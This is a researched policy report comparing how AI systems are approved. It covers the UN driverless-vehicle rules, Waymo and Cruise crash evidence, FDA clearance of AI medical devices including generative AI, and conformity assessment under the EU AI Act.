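On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum, WP.29, adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide to the drafts, explains how the texts differ. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places that approve a type of vehicle before sale, such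 as the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to use it.

Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within their operational domain, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month.

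A system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The rules set no numerical threshold. Under a proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the human driver is a general comparator, and manufacturers would explain how they apply it. For example, they may model a reference driver or compare the system's behaviour with what a good driver would do. Neither approach is presumed to be better.

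The choice of human driver can decide the result of the comparison. Suppose the shuttle company simulates a human driver and asks whether that driver would have hit the pedestrian beside the bus. At 15 km/h, a driver who reacts in three-quarters of a second travels 3.1 metres before braking, and one who takes a second and a half travels 6.3 metres. The shuttle will look much better beside the driver who reacts more slowly. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, accepts the comparison as a general concept but told regulators that it is insufficient without objective criteria. The European Transport Safety Council, in a related objection to an earlier EU draft, wanted regulators to set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers only to show that they meet it.

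ETSC has the stronger argument in principle, since how much risk the public should bear is a public decision. But even if regulators had set a limit on deaths per mile, no manufacturer could drive enough miles before release to show that its vehicles met it.

A manufacturer must run a safety management system that covers development, production and the vehicle's time in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's account, says this includes periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company. The audits examine how the organisation works, including who may delay a release, how engineers report hazards and whether staff are competent. They can also become a check of paperwork. In July, a drafting group proposed deleting a sentence of the guidance that expected companies to develop competence through structured training. The proposed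 replacement focuses on whether companies have and maintain training plans.

The safety case has to show that the manufacturer has identified the hazards, dealt with them and validated the system for its stated operating domain. Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can run millions of encounters, but only with behaviour that somebody has modelled. Track tests use a physical vehicle, but in artificial traffic. Road tests rarely include the most dangerous events.

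The rules require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible and that they understand their limits. The natural way is to run the same event in simulation and on a track, then compare the results. If the simulated shuttle stops in 4.3 metres and the real one takes 5.1, the simulator overstates the vehicle's braking performance, and 50,000 successful simulations will repeat the same error. The authority can audit this work, ask for demonstrations or require more tests.

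The assessor can also run its own confirmatory tests. According to draft guidance from spring 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), these may take place inside the operational domain, at its edge or beyond it, and may be simulations. The assessor chooses scenarios based on the vehicle's domain, the safety case and other factors. This is efficient, but an assessor who relies too heavily on the safety case is unlikely to test for a hazard missing from it. The guidance suggests judging coverage by the environment, the driving skills involved, the type of scenario and the traffic rules, and says that none of these is enough alone.

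Assessors have similar discretion under other parts of the draft. A vehicle that crashes during approval testing does not automatically fail, but the manufacturer must find the cause and, if the system contributed, show before approval that it has fixed the problem. For trials with people, the drafters want participants who resemble real users, with "testing not limited to engineers", and encourage companies to justify the number of participants by calculation. However, they removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size from the guidance on testing how a vehicle falls back to a safe state. Test laboratories do not need formal accreditation.

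GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the UN rules for automated driving systems (ADS) rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. One reason is that, as a University of York blog post points out, engineers have no detailed specification of how a vehicle should behave in all possible conditions, so they struggle to define what counts as passing. The UN text also requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", which no finite set of tests could establish.

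The European Union had reached a similar conclusion in its earlier rule for driverless systems, which keeps performance tests but adds a review of the manufacturer's documents because the systems are so complex. Fixed tests would also let developers optimize for the tests themselves, as some do with language-model benchmarks. And the drafters needed a text that countries with very different approval systems could all accept. These are good reasons not to rely on fixed tests alone, but they do not rule out a minimum set, such as stopping for a child-sized dummy at night, that a vehicle would have to pass whatever else its safety case contained.

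Under Regulation 185, a national approval authority reviews the management system, the safety case and the test results before granting or refusing approval. The instructions for this review have gaps. In September the United Kingdom listed requirements in the regulation that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from detecting the road to choosing the manoeuvre. An assessor cannot easily determine why such a system acted as it did, or reproduce its behaviour after a crash. WP.29 received the guidance document in November (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and the drafters expect WP.29 to adopt it in March 2027.

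### Who approves driverless vehicles

In the United States, the federal government does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall afterwards. By law, those standards must be specific and objective, so they are better suited to measurable properties such as seat belt strength than to the quality of a safety argument. As of May 2026, none covered the safety of automated driving. A company that adds sensors and software to a conventional car can therefore meet every federal standard without the federal government assessing how the car drives. About ten weeks before the Cruise collision, Koopman (2023) told Congress that the rules placed no meaningful limits on companies developing the technology.

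NHTSA has moved towards safety cases in 2026, though only on a voluntary basis. Its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), published in January, asked for comments on the UN draft. In July it began updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management, and it will take comments until July 2027. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. If NHTSA does adopt safety cases, Consumer Reports wants it to require independent assessment, because under self-certification the author of a safety case could be the only one to judge it.

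NHTSA is also working through older rules that assume a human driver. Its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) covers how 81 federal standards apply to new designs. This will help companies that want to sell vehicles without steering wheels, but it has little bearing on whether the software drives well.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it may legally drive itself, and a named company is answerable for how it drives. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall. A vehicle could meet only one of these aims. For example, if driverless taxis were as safe as good drivers but drew passengers away from trains, total casualties might rise. The government has planned to start the full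 system in the second half of 2027.

China combines approval with a mandatory national standard. Its delegate told the UN working party in January that the standard builds on the UN draft but has additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved two cars for narrow domains, one of them for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h. Both cars can drive themselves but need a person ready to take over. The EU has also moved gradually, limiting fully automated vehicles to small production runs. In 2026 it set out to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves.

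### What robotaxi crash data add

Once a fleet has driven far enough, regulators can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. One of the most detailed comparisons comes from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers all of Waymo's driverless miles up to the end of January 2025. It compares crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA against a human benchmark adjusted to the same vehicle types, road types and cities.

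| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions between vehicles at junctions, with any injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Collisions between vehicles at junctions, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |

Waymo later reported reductions of 91% in crashes with serious injuries and 80% in crashes with any injury, over 96 million miles up to June 2025. Waymo's employees did much of this research, but the crash reports are public, and differences this large are hard to explain by errors in the benchmark.

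The main strength of the data is that they cover the weakest parts of a safety case. They include crashes whether or not anyone had listed the hazard that caused them, and they reflect how other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians really behave. No simulation could have given the same assurance, and a test programme of 57 million miles would have amounted to running the service.

The comparison still doesn't show that Waymo meets the UN threshold, because the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If a competent and careful driver has half as many serious crashes as the average driver, the 85% reduction becomes 70%, and the lower end of the interval changes from a 39% reduction to a 22% increase. Waymo is probably safer than a careful driver too, but under that assumption the data from these 56.7 million miles would not prove it. Average American drivers would have caused only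 about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would be weak evidence of safety.

The results also don't carry over to other companies. Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had at least 14 crashes in Austin between the summer of 2025 and April 2026. Nobody can say whether that is a high number without knowing how many miles the cars drove and having a comparable benchmark. Consumer Reports has asked NHTSA to collect mileage data along with crash data.

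A low average injury rate can also hide a specific danger. In autumn 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, as the imaginary shuttle did. NHTSA investigated, and Waymo recalled the software in December. The cars had not hit a child in any of these incidents, so injury statistics would not have revealed the problem.

### The Cruise collision

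Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until 2 October 2023. That evening a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, which it was designed to do after a minor crash. The car dragged the woman, who was still underneath, about six metres at up to 7.7 miles an hour, and she was severely injured.

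Moving out of traffic after a crash is usually sensible, so the manoeuvre would probably look harmless on a list of requirements. It is dangerous only if somebody is under the car. In this crash a woman was, and the software had lost track of her. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to study the crash, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

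Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting regulators. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for the company, the employees planned to play the full video without explaining it. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency.

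California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both the danger of the vehicles and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise had also omitted from its written reports to NHTSA that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a penalty of 1.5 million dollars for the omission. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a further 500,000 dollars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

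The car had recorded what happened, so the data recorder that the UN rules require would not have solved this problem. The regulators depended on the company to show them the record and point out what mattered. An assessor reviewing a safety case before a vehicle enters service likewise depends on the manufacturer, which holds the test results, the discarded runs and the list of hazards it decided not to pursue.

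Regulators can reduce this dependence by collecting the data directly and by punishing omissions as well as lies. Under the British Act, once the relevant provisions are in force, a company will commit a crime if it withholds safety information about its vehicles or gives false information. The penalties will be heavier if the vehicle goes on to kill or seriously injure someone.

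## Review of AI medical devices before sale in the United States

In the United States, companies that make AI medical devices usually need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell them, whereas car makers certify their own vehicles. The device company runs the tests and submits the results to FDA reviewers, who decide whether the evidence is good enough. About 78% of the AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 were for radiology (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

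### Three routes to market

A device's route to market depends mainly on its risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale. The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from class I (lowest risk) to class III (highest).

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The company picks a device that is already legally on sale, called the *predicate*, and argues that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The two devices must have the same general purpose. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness and the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA does not normally require a clinical trial for this route.

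The *De Novo* route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no suitable predicate. The company must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category with its own conditions, called special controls, and the device can then serve as a predicate for later devices.

*Premarket approval* is for class III devices, such as many implants that keep patients alive. It has the strictest requirements of any review pathway, including clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

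*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 AI devices authorised by the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and 2 through premarket approval, and 2 were exempt. FDA reviewers have therefore decided whether nearly all AI devices are as good as older ones, without deciding whether patients do better with them than without them.

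### A mammogram reader's route through 510(k)

Transpara is software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical that helps doctors read screening mammograms. It marks suspicious spots and scores each exam from 1 to 10. According to the FDA database, the agency received the application on 27 June 2018 and cleared Transpara on 21 November. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, hosts copies of the clearance letter and ScreenPoint's public summary.

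The predicate was OsteoDetect, which helps doctors find broken wrists. ScreenPoint acknowledged that the two products look for different things, in different images, from different patients. But both mark up medical images for a doctor who makes the final decision, and ScreenPoint argued that the differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness.

ScreenPoint's comparison with OsteoDetect had some basis, because OsteoDetect had come through De Novo and the FDA had therefore already set special controls for this kind of software, which ScreenPoint followed. But OsteoDetect reads wrist fractures, so ScreenPoint had to supply its own evidence about breast cancer.

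ScreenPoint first tested the software against its written requirements. It then ran the algorithm alone on mammograms that were not in the training data. These came from several European centres and four makes of machine. ScreenPoint called this second test validation, although it used only stored images. The algorithm found 94% of malignant calcifications (specks of calcium) and 72% of malignant soft-tissue lesions.

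It also made about 0.26 false marks per image, or roughly one per woman, since a screening exam usually has four images. Because cancer is rare in ordinary screening, most marks there would be false.

Fourteen radiologists read 240 stored exams from two American centres, once with the Transpara software and once without. Their average AUC, or chance of ranking an exam with cancer above one without, rose from 0.866 to 0.886 (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.010 to 0.030). The main test required a statistically significant improvement, so a smaller gain could also have passed. Transpara alone scored 0.887, so the radiologists who used it did no better on average than the software.

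Cancer was present in 100 of the 240 exams, compared with about 5 in 1,000 women in ordinary screening. The higher share made the study practical, because an ordinary sample with 100 cancers would contain about 20,000 exams, and 14 radiologists would have had to read each of them twice. The higher prevalence does not by itself change the AUC, but radiologists may read differently when they expect many cancers and when no patient is waiting for the result.

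The clearance allows ScreenPoint to sell Transpara as an aid for doctors qualified to read mammograms, who should not base decisions on the software alone. This wording leaves the doctor accountable for the diagnosis. In its letter, the FDA also reminded ScreenPoint of its duties to register the device, report adverse events and follow manufacturing quality rules. Clearance therefore provides some accountability by tying the device to a named company with legal obligations, but it does much less to help a patient find out whether the software contributed to a missed cancer.

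### How gaps in evidence pass down the chain

Once the FDA has cleared a device, the next version can use it as the predicate. In December 2019 the FDA cleared Transpara 1.5.0 by comparison with version 1.3.0, from 2018. In the summary hosted by Innolitics, ScreenPoint reports tests of the algorithm alone and says that detection improved but gives no figures. It cites the study of the older version as evidence that Transpara helps radiologists.

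This assumes that a better algorithm will help radiologists at least as much as the old one did. That is plausible but not certain, because radiologists might trust an improved version too much and stop looking for what it misses.

ScreenPoint ran a new study when Transpara began to read three-dimensional mammograms. Innolitics records that 18 radiologists read 240 of these exams, and that their average AUC rose from 0.833 to 0.863. The FDA cleared that version in March 2020. For later versions, ScreenPoint went back to testing the algorithm alone, using 9,122 exams for version 1.7.0 and 10,690 for version 1.7.2, according to Innolitics.

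Innolitics found no fixed pass mark in the summary for version 1.7.0. The new version had to be *non-inferior* to the last one, meaning no worse by more than a set margin. Small losses can add up over successive versions. If each version may have an AUC up to 0.02 below its predecessor's, five successive versions could lose 0.10 in total, although each passed its own test. ScreenPoint raised Transpara's score from 0.929 to 0.949 on ordinary mammograms, but the comparison would have allowed a small decline.

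A well-chosen fixed pass mark prevents this drift. For the 2026 clearance of Aidoc software that alerts doctors to possible brain aneurysms, Innolitics lists goals of 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The software achieved 87.8% and 91.6%, but it could have met the sensitivity goal while missing one aneurysm in five.

None of these tests of Transpara, including the earliest, measured whether using it reduced deaths or advanced cancers among women, and a company does not have to measure either outcome for a new version that only has to match its predecessor. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the 510(k) process lets such omissions spread through chains of devices. Windecker and colleagues add that the rules do not stop a company from using a voluntarily recalled device as its predicate.

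### How much clinical evidence cleared devices have

For each of the 903 devices, Windecker and colleagues searched the FDA's public documents for a *clinical performance study*, which tests how well a device performs in a clinical setting. They found one for 505 devices (56%). The documents stated that no such study had been done for 218 devices (24%) and were unclear for 180 (20%).

Even when a device had been studied, the public documents often gave little detail about the study. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing records, 41 followed patients forward in time without randomising them, and 12 were randomised trials. The documents did not give the design of the other 259. Only 29% of the studies had information on results by sex, and 23% by age group. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would therefore struggle to find out whether a device had worked well on people of that age.

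These figures are based on public information, so they may omit evidence that the FDA received but did not publish. Windecker and colleagues also did not search medical journals. Some devices have little need for a clinical study. For example, a clinical trial of software that arranges scans into a work list would be a poor use of patients' time.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials of the 1,357 devices, using trial numbers on FDA summary pages and searches of the medical literature. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, and only 3 (0.2%) to trials whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit.

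The figure of 34 is probably too low a count of prospective studies. Windecker and colleagues had found 53 prospective or randomised studies among far fewer devices, and the search by Abulibdeh and colleagues could have missed trials that were unregistered or had no link on an FDA page. However, their own table classes 4 of the 34 trials as retrospective. The finding about patient outcomes is more reliable, because even if the search had missed nine out of ten such trials, the true number would be 30, still only about 2% of the devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare these devices with devices without AI, so they cannot tell whether AI devices have less evidence than others.

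### What recalls reveal

If missing evidence matters, devices without clinical studies should have more problems after they go on sale. Two research teams tested this by counting recalls, which range from correcting software to removing a product from use.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), in 182 recall events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

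The 43% is a share of recall events, and one device can account for several. Only 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year. Still, recalls seem to come early. The estimated share of devices with a recall grew by 3.1 percentage points over the next two years and by 1.7 over the two after that, so the yearly risk fell steadily.

The odds ratio of 2.8 may partly reflect differences between products. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and, roughly, the year of clearance, but not for whether a product was software alone or included hardware. A scanner with an AI feature can be recalled because a part is dangerous, and a clinical study of the AI would not prevent that. Of the 182 recall events, 27 concerned physical or biochemical hazards.

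Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did make this adjustment. They used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, 43 of which had been subject to a recall, and modelled the time from authorisation to recall. Products that combined hardware and software had over four times the recall rate of software alone, after adjustment. The effect of clinical studies was much less clear:

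| Clinical study in the FDA's public documents | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled | Modelled risk within a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Unclear | 180 | 13 | 7.2% | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

The modelled risks are for a typical radiology product with hardware and no reported problems. In the raw figures, devices without a study were three times as likely to have a recall as devices with one, a gap that chance would rarely produce. In the model, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and the intervals for the two groups overlap almost completely. For devices with unclear information, the adjusted hazard ratio was 1.39, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, meaning no effect. Ren and colleagues still count this as a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability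 that the ratio was above 1.

The data are consistent with clinical studies substantially reducing recalls, but also with no effect. With only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 candidate factors, Ren and colleagues used a method that shrinks weak associations towards zero. They also adjusted for problems reported after sale. If clinical studies prevent recalls by catching faults early, they will also reduce the number of these reports, so adjusting for the reports hides part of the benefit.

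Recalls are a poor measure of reliability because neither team knew how often the devices were used, and a rarely used device is less likely to be recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that these companies may have rushed their launches, but the companies may instead have more customers and better systems for handling complaints.

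A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault. If an AI tool and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the hospital may put it down to a difficult scan. A company can also fix a fault in a routine software update, which Lee and colleagues would not have counted unless the company labelled it a recall. A low recall rate may therefore mean that a device works well, or that its faults go unnoticed or are fixed without a recall.

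### Whether clearance should require proof of benefit

Defenders of the present system can reply that FDA clearance settles only whether a company may sell a device for a stated use. Whether the device improves patients' health also depends on which patients a hospital uses it for, what the doctors do with the results and what treatment is available. For example, a hospital with no surgeon may not save any patients by using a scan reader, even a perfectly accurate one.

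Trials of patient outcomes can also be impractically large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² patients in each of two groups, where p is the average risk and d is the difference in risk between the groups. A trial would need about 1,850 patients in total to detect that an AI tool cuts hospital readmissions from 20% to 15%, but about 143,000 to detect that a screening tool cuts deaths from 5 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000.

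Abulibdeh and colleagues want outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after a device is cleared. Such trials would suit the first tool but be useless for the second. The researchers recognise that the company may replace the software before a trial ends.

The reply is right about what clearance means, but it works only if someone else checks whether the device benefits patients, and often no one is required to. Abulibdeh and colleagues observe that insurers pay for cleared devices without evidence of better outcomes, and that companies use American clearance to sell in countries with weaker regulators. A hospital abroad may then treat an FDA decision about equivalence as proof that a tool will help its patients. That assumption is risky, because the Epic sepsis model's results varied even between American hospitals.

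Large trials are possible with funding. MASAI, a randomised trial that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite, tested mammogram reading supported by the AI software Transpara in Sweden's screening programme. The trial began more than two years after the FDA had cleared Transpara.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Transpara always performs the same task, so a company can test it on a sample of mammograms, but a medical chatbot may receive almost any question. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how to review such products. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes a passage in which the agency accepts that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for conventional testing.

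The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices is not guidance and changes no policy. The law firm Covington (2026) reads it as a sign that the FDA does not plan a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. The FDA already cleared one such product, UpDoc, through the existing 510(k) route in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a fixed protocol underlies the conversation.

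The FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, in four steps:

1. It gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs someone to act, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts on its own.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong answer would cause if someone relied on it. Software that suggests a cream for poison ivy ranks low, while software that advises a patient how to adjust their insulin ranks high, even though it only provides information. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

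The FDA would look at what the software does in practice. An instruction would still count as an instruction if the software added "talk to your doctor". Reviewers would also consider whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions to the patient. They would count it as a fault if the software sent everyone to hospital.

### Testing a device as if it were a doctor

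The FDA suggests assessing generative AI medical devices in a similar way to doctors. Doctors sit exams, work under supervision and face further checks during their careers, but nobody tests them on every case they might meet. For AI, assessment would start with a set of benchmarks for the finished device as patients or clinicians would use it. Testing only the underlying model would not be enough.

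Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover. Some concern safety, such as recognising an emergency, staying within the approved task and indicating uncertainty. Others cover medical knowledge, dose calculations and clear communication. Testers would also repeat and reword questions to check that answers stay consistent, and compare results across patient groups. Software that takes actions would have to detect when its tools fail and wait for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

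The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could, in rising order of rigour, use past patient records, run the device silently alongside normal care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge how the device handles real cases, or carry out a prospective study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence, but not every product would need a prospective study. Where there is no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician.

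The analogy with doctors is useful for showing that an exam is only the beginning, but less useful for interpreting exam scores. A doctor who passes usually has many abilities that the exam did not test, such as noticing that a patient is confused. The experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues showed that a language model's exam score gives no such assurance. A fault in a widely sold device can also recur in every hospital that uses it, whereas a poor doctor harms only their own patients. Because a device cannot lose a licence or be sued as a doctor can, the FDA would still have to establish which company is accountable for its mistakes.

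### What the comments dispute

The FDA took comments until 19 October. It received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a RAPS news report. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but objects that neither companies nor reviewers could place a device on them consistently. The Chamber, a business federation, wants objective criteria and worked examples. It also fears that a small difference in how the FDA describes a device could greatly increase the requirements, tempting companies to design around the boundaries. This criticism is fair, because "your risk is high" and "you should see a doctor about your risk" are almost the same message but could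 fall on different steps of the scale.

The FDA and the Chamber also disagree about products for patients. The FDA suggests that these may carry more risk because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The Chamber replies that a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment is much less dangerous than one that recommends changing a medicine today. Both can be right, because a doctor may catch a mistake at the appointment, but only if the patient waits for it.

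The Chamber also rejects the word "competency", because it implies a general ability that the software may not have. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. These tasks closely resemble the FDA's proposed benchmarks, so the two sides disagree less about the tests than about what a company may claim once its software passes them.

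The most important question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty", a phrase quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), in return for closer monitoring after sale. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale tests one version of a product at one time and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the change because it sells services to the companies that would save money.

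Monitoring catches common failures and sudden changes well, but it is slow to catch rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations and holds 100,000 conversations a month. Clinicians who review a random 1,000 of them each month would need two and a half years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply. By then the chatbot would have given about 300 dangerous replies. Complaints and targeted reviews could speed this up, but patients do not always know that advice was wrong.

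Abulibdeh and colleagues, whose study came out the day after the discussion paper, want more evidence before clearance, including tests on varied groups of patients. Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which clearance would lapse unless the company produced confirming data by a deadline. Companies could then sell their devices sooner and would have a strong reason to finish their studies.

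The FDA may not have the legal power to accept weaker evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward, a question it left open in the paper. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* argues that the proposals for review before sale fit existing procedures but that the monitoring ideas may need new authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. If the FDA made this trade and then could not enforce the monitoring, patients would bear the extra uncertainty and get nothing in return.

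## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, the company that makes a high-risk AI system usually decides for itself whether the system may go on sale, whereas in the United States, FDA officials make that decision for most AI medical devices. The company checks the system against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that it conforms. Independent assessors take part only for some biometric systems and for AI in certain regulated products. The Act became law in August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

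### From classification to the CE mark

A company that wants to sell software that ranks job applicants by reading their CVs must first check that the Act does not ban it. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Ranking CVs is legal, but Annex III of the Act lists it as a high-risk use, along with scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot.

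Both categories have limits. A system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. The company has to record its reasons and register the system, but a 2026 amendment dropped the summary of those reasons from the public register. Software that ranks applicants doesn't qualify for this exemption, because it profiles people. For products, the same amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only shortens the wait for a lift no longer counts, unless its failure could endanger someone.

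The company then has to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and show in its technical documentation that it has done so. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the system's purpose, design, training data, test results and known limitations. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, with named people responsible for each.

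A company that builds on someone else's language model may struggle to write this documentation. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist for recruitment software. In their example, a language model extracts details from CVs, scores applicants and helps produce a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final choice. The company selling the software is legally responsible for the whole system, but only the model's developer knows how the model was trained. Punzi and colleagues warn that the seller may be unable to collect the evidence it needs, which would also leave the employer and applicants with less information.

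The 2026 amendment partly addresses this problem by requiring the seller and the model's supplier to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Authorities can fine those that do not. But the supplier can only share information it has. If it never measured how its model treats CVs written in Maltese, the seller will have to test that itself.

After the conformity assessment, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the system's compliance. It then adds the CE mark. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so a CE mark without a number means the company assessed the system itself. Finally, the company enters most Annex III systems in an EU database. The public can look up the CV software there, but not systems for policing or border control, which go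 in a restricted section.

### Who carries out the assessment

The assessment route depends on the kind of system:

| System | Who assesses it | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as recruitment, exams and credit | The company that makes it | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The company, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
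| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other products | Whoever the existing product law specifies, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in aircraft, road vehicles and machinery | Whoever the sector's own rules specify | When the sector's rules adopt the requirements (for machinery, by 2 August 2028) |

In a self-assessment, the company checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation against Articles 9 to 15, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to see any of this before the system goes on sale, although authorities can ask for it later.

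A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data, ask the company for further tests, and run its own if the company's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model, including its parameters. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for biometric systems. It then audits the quality management system periodically.

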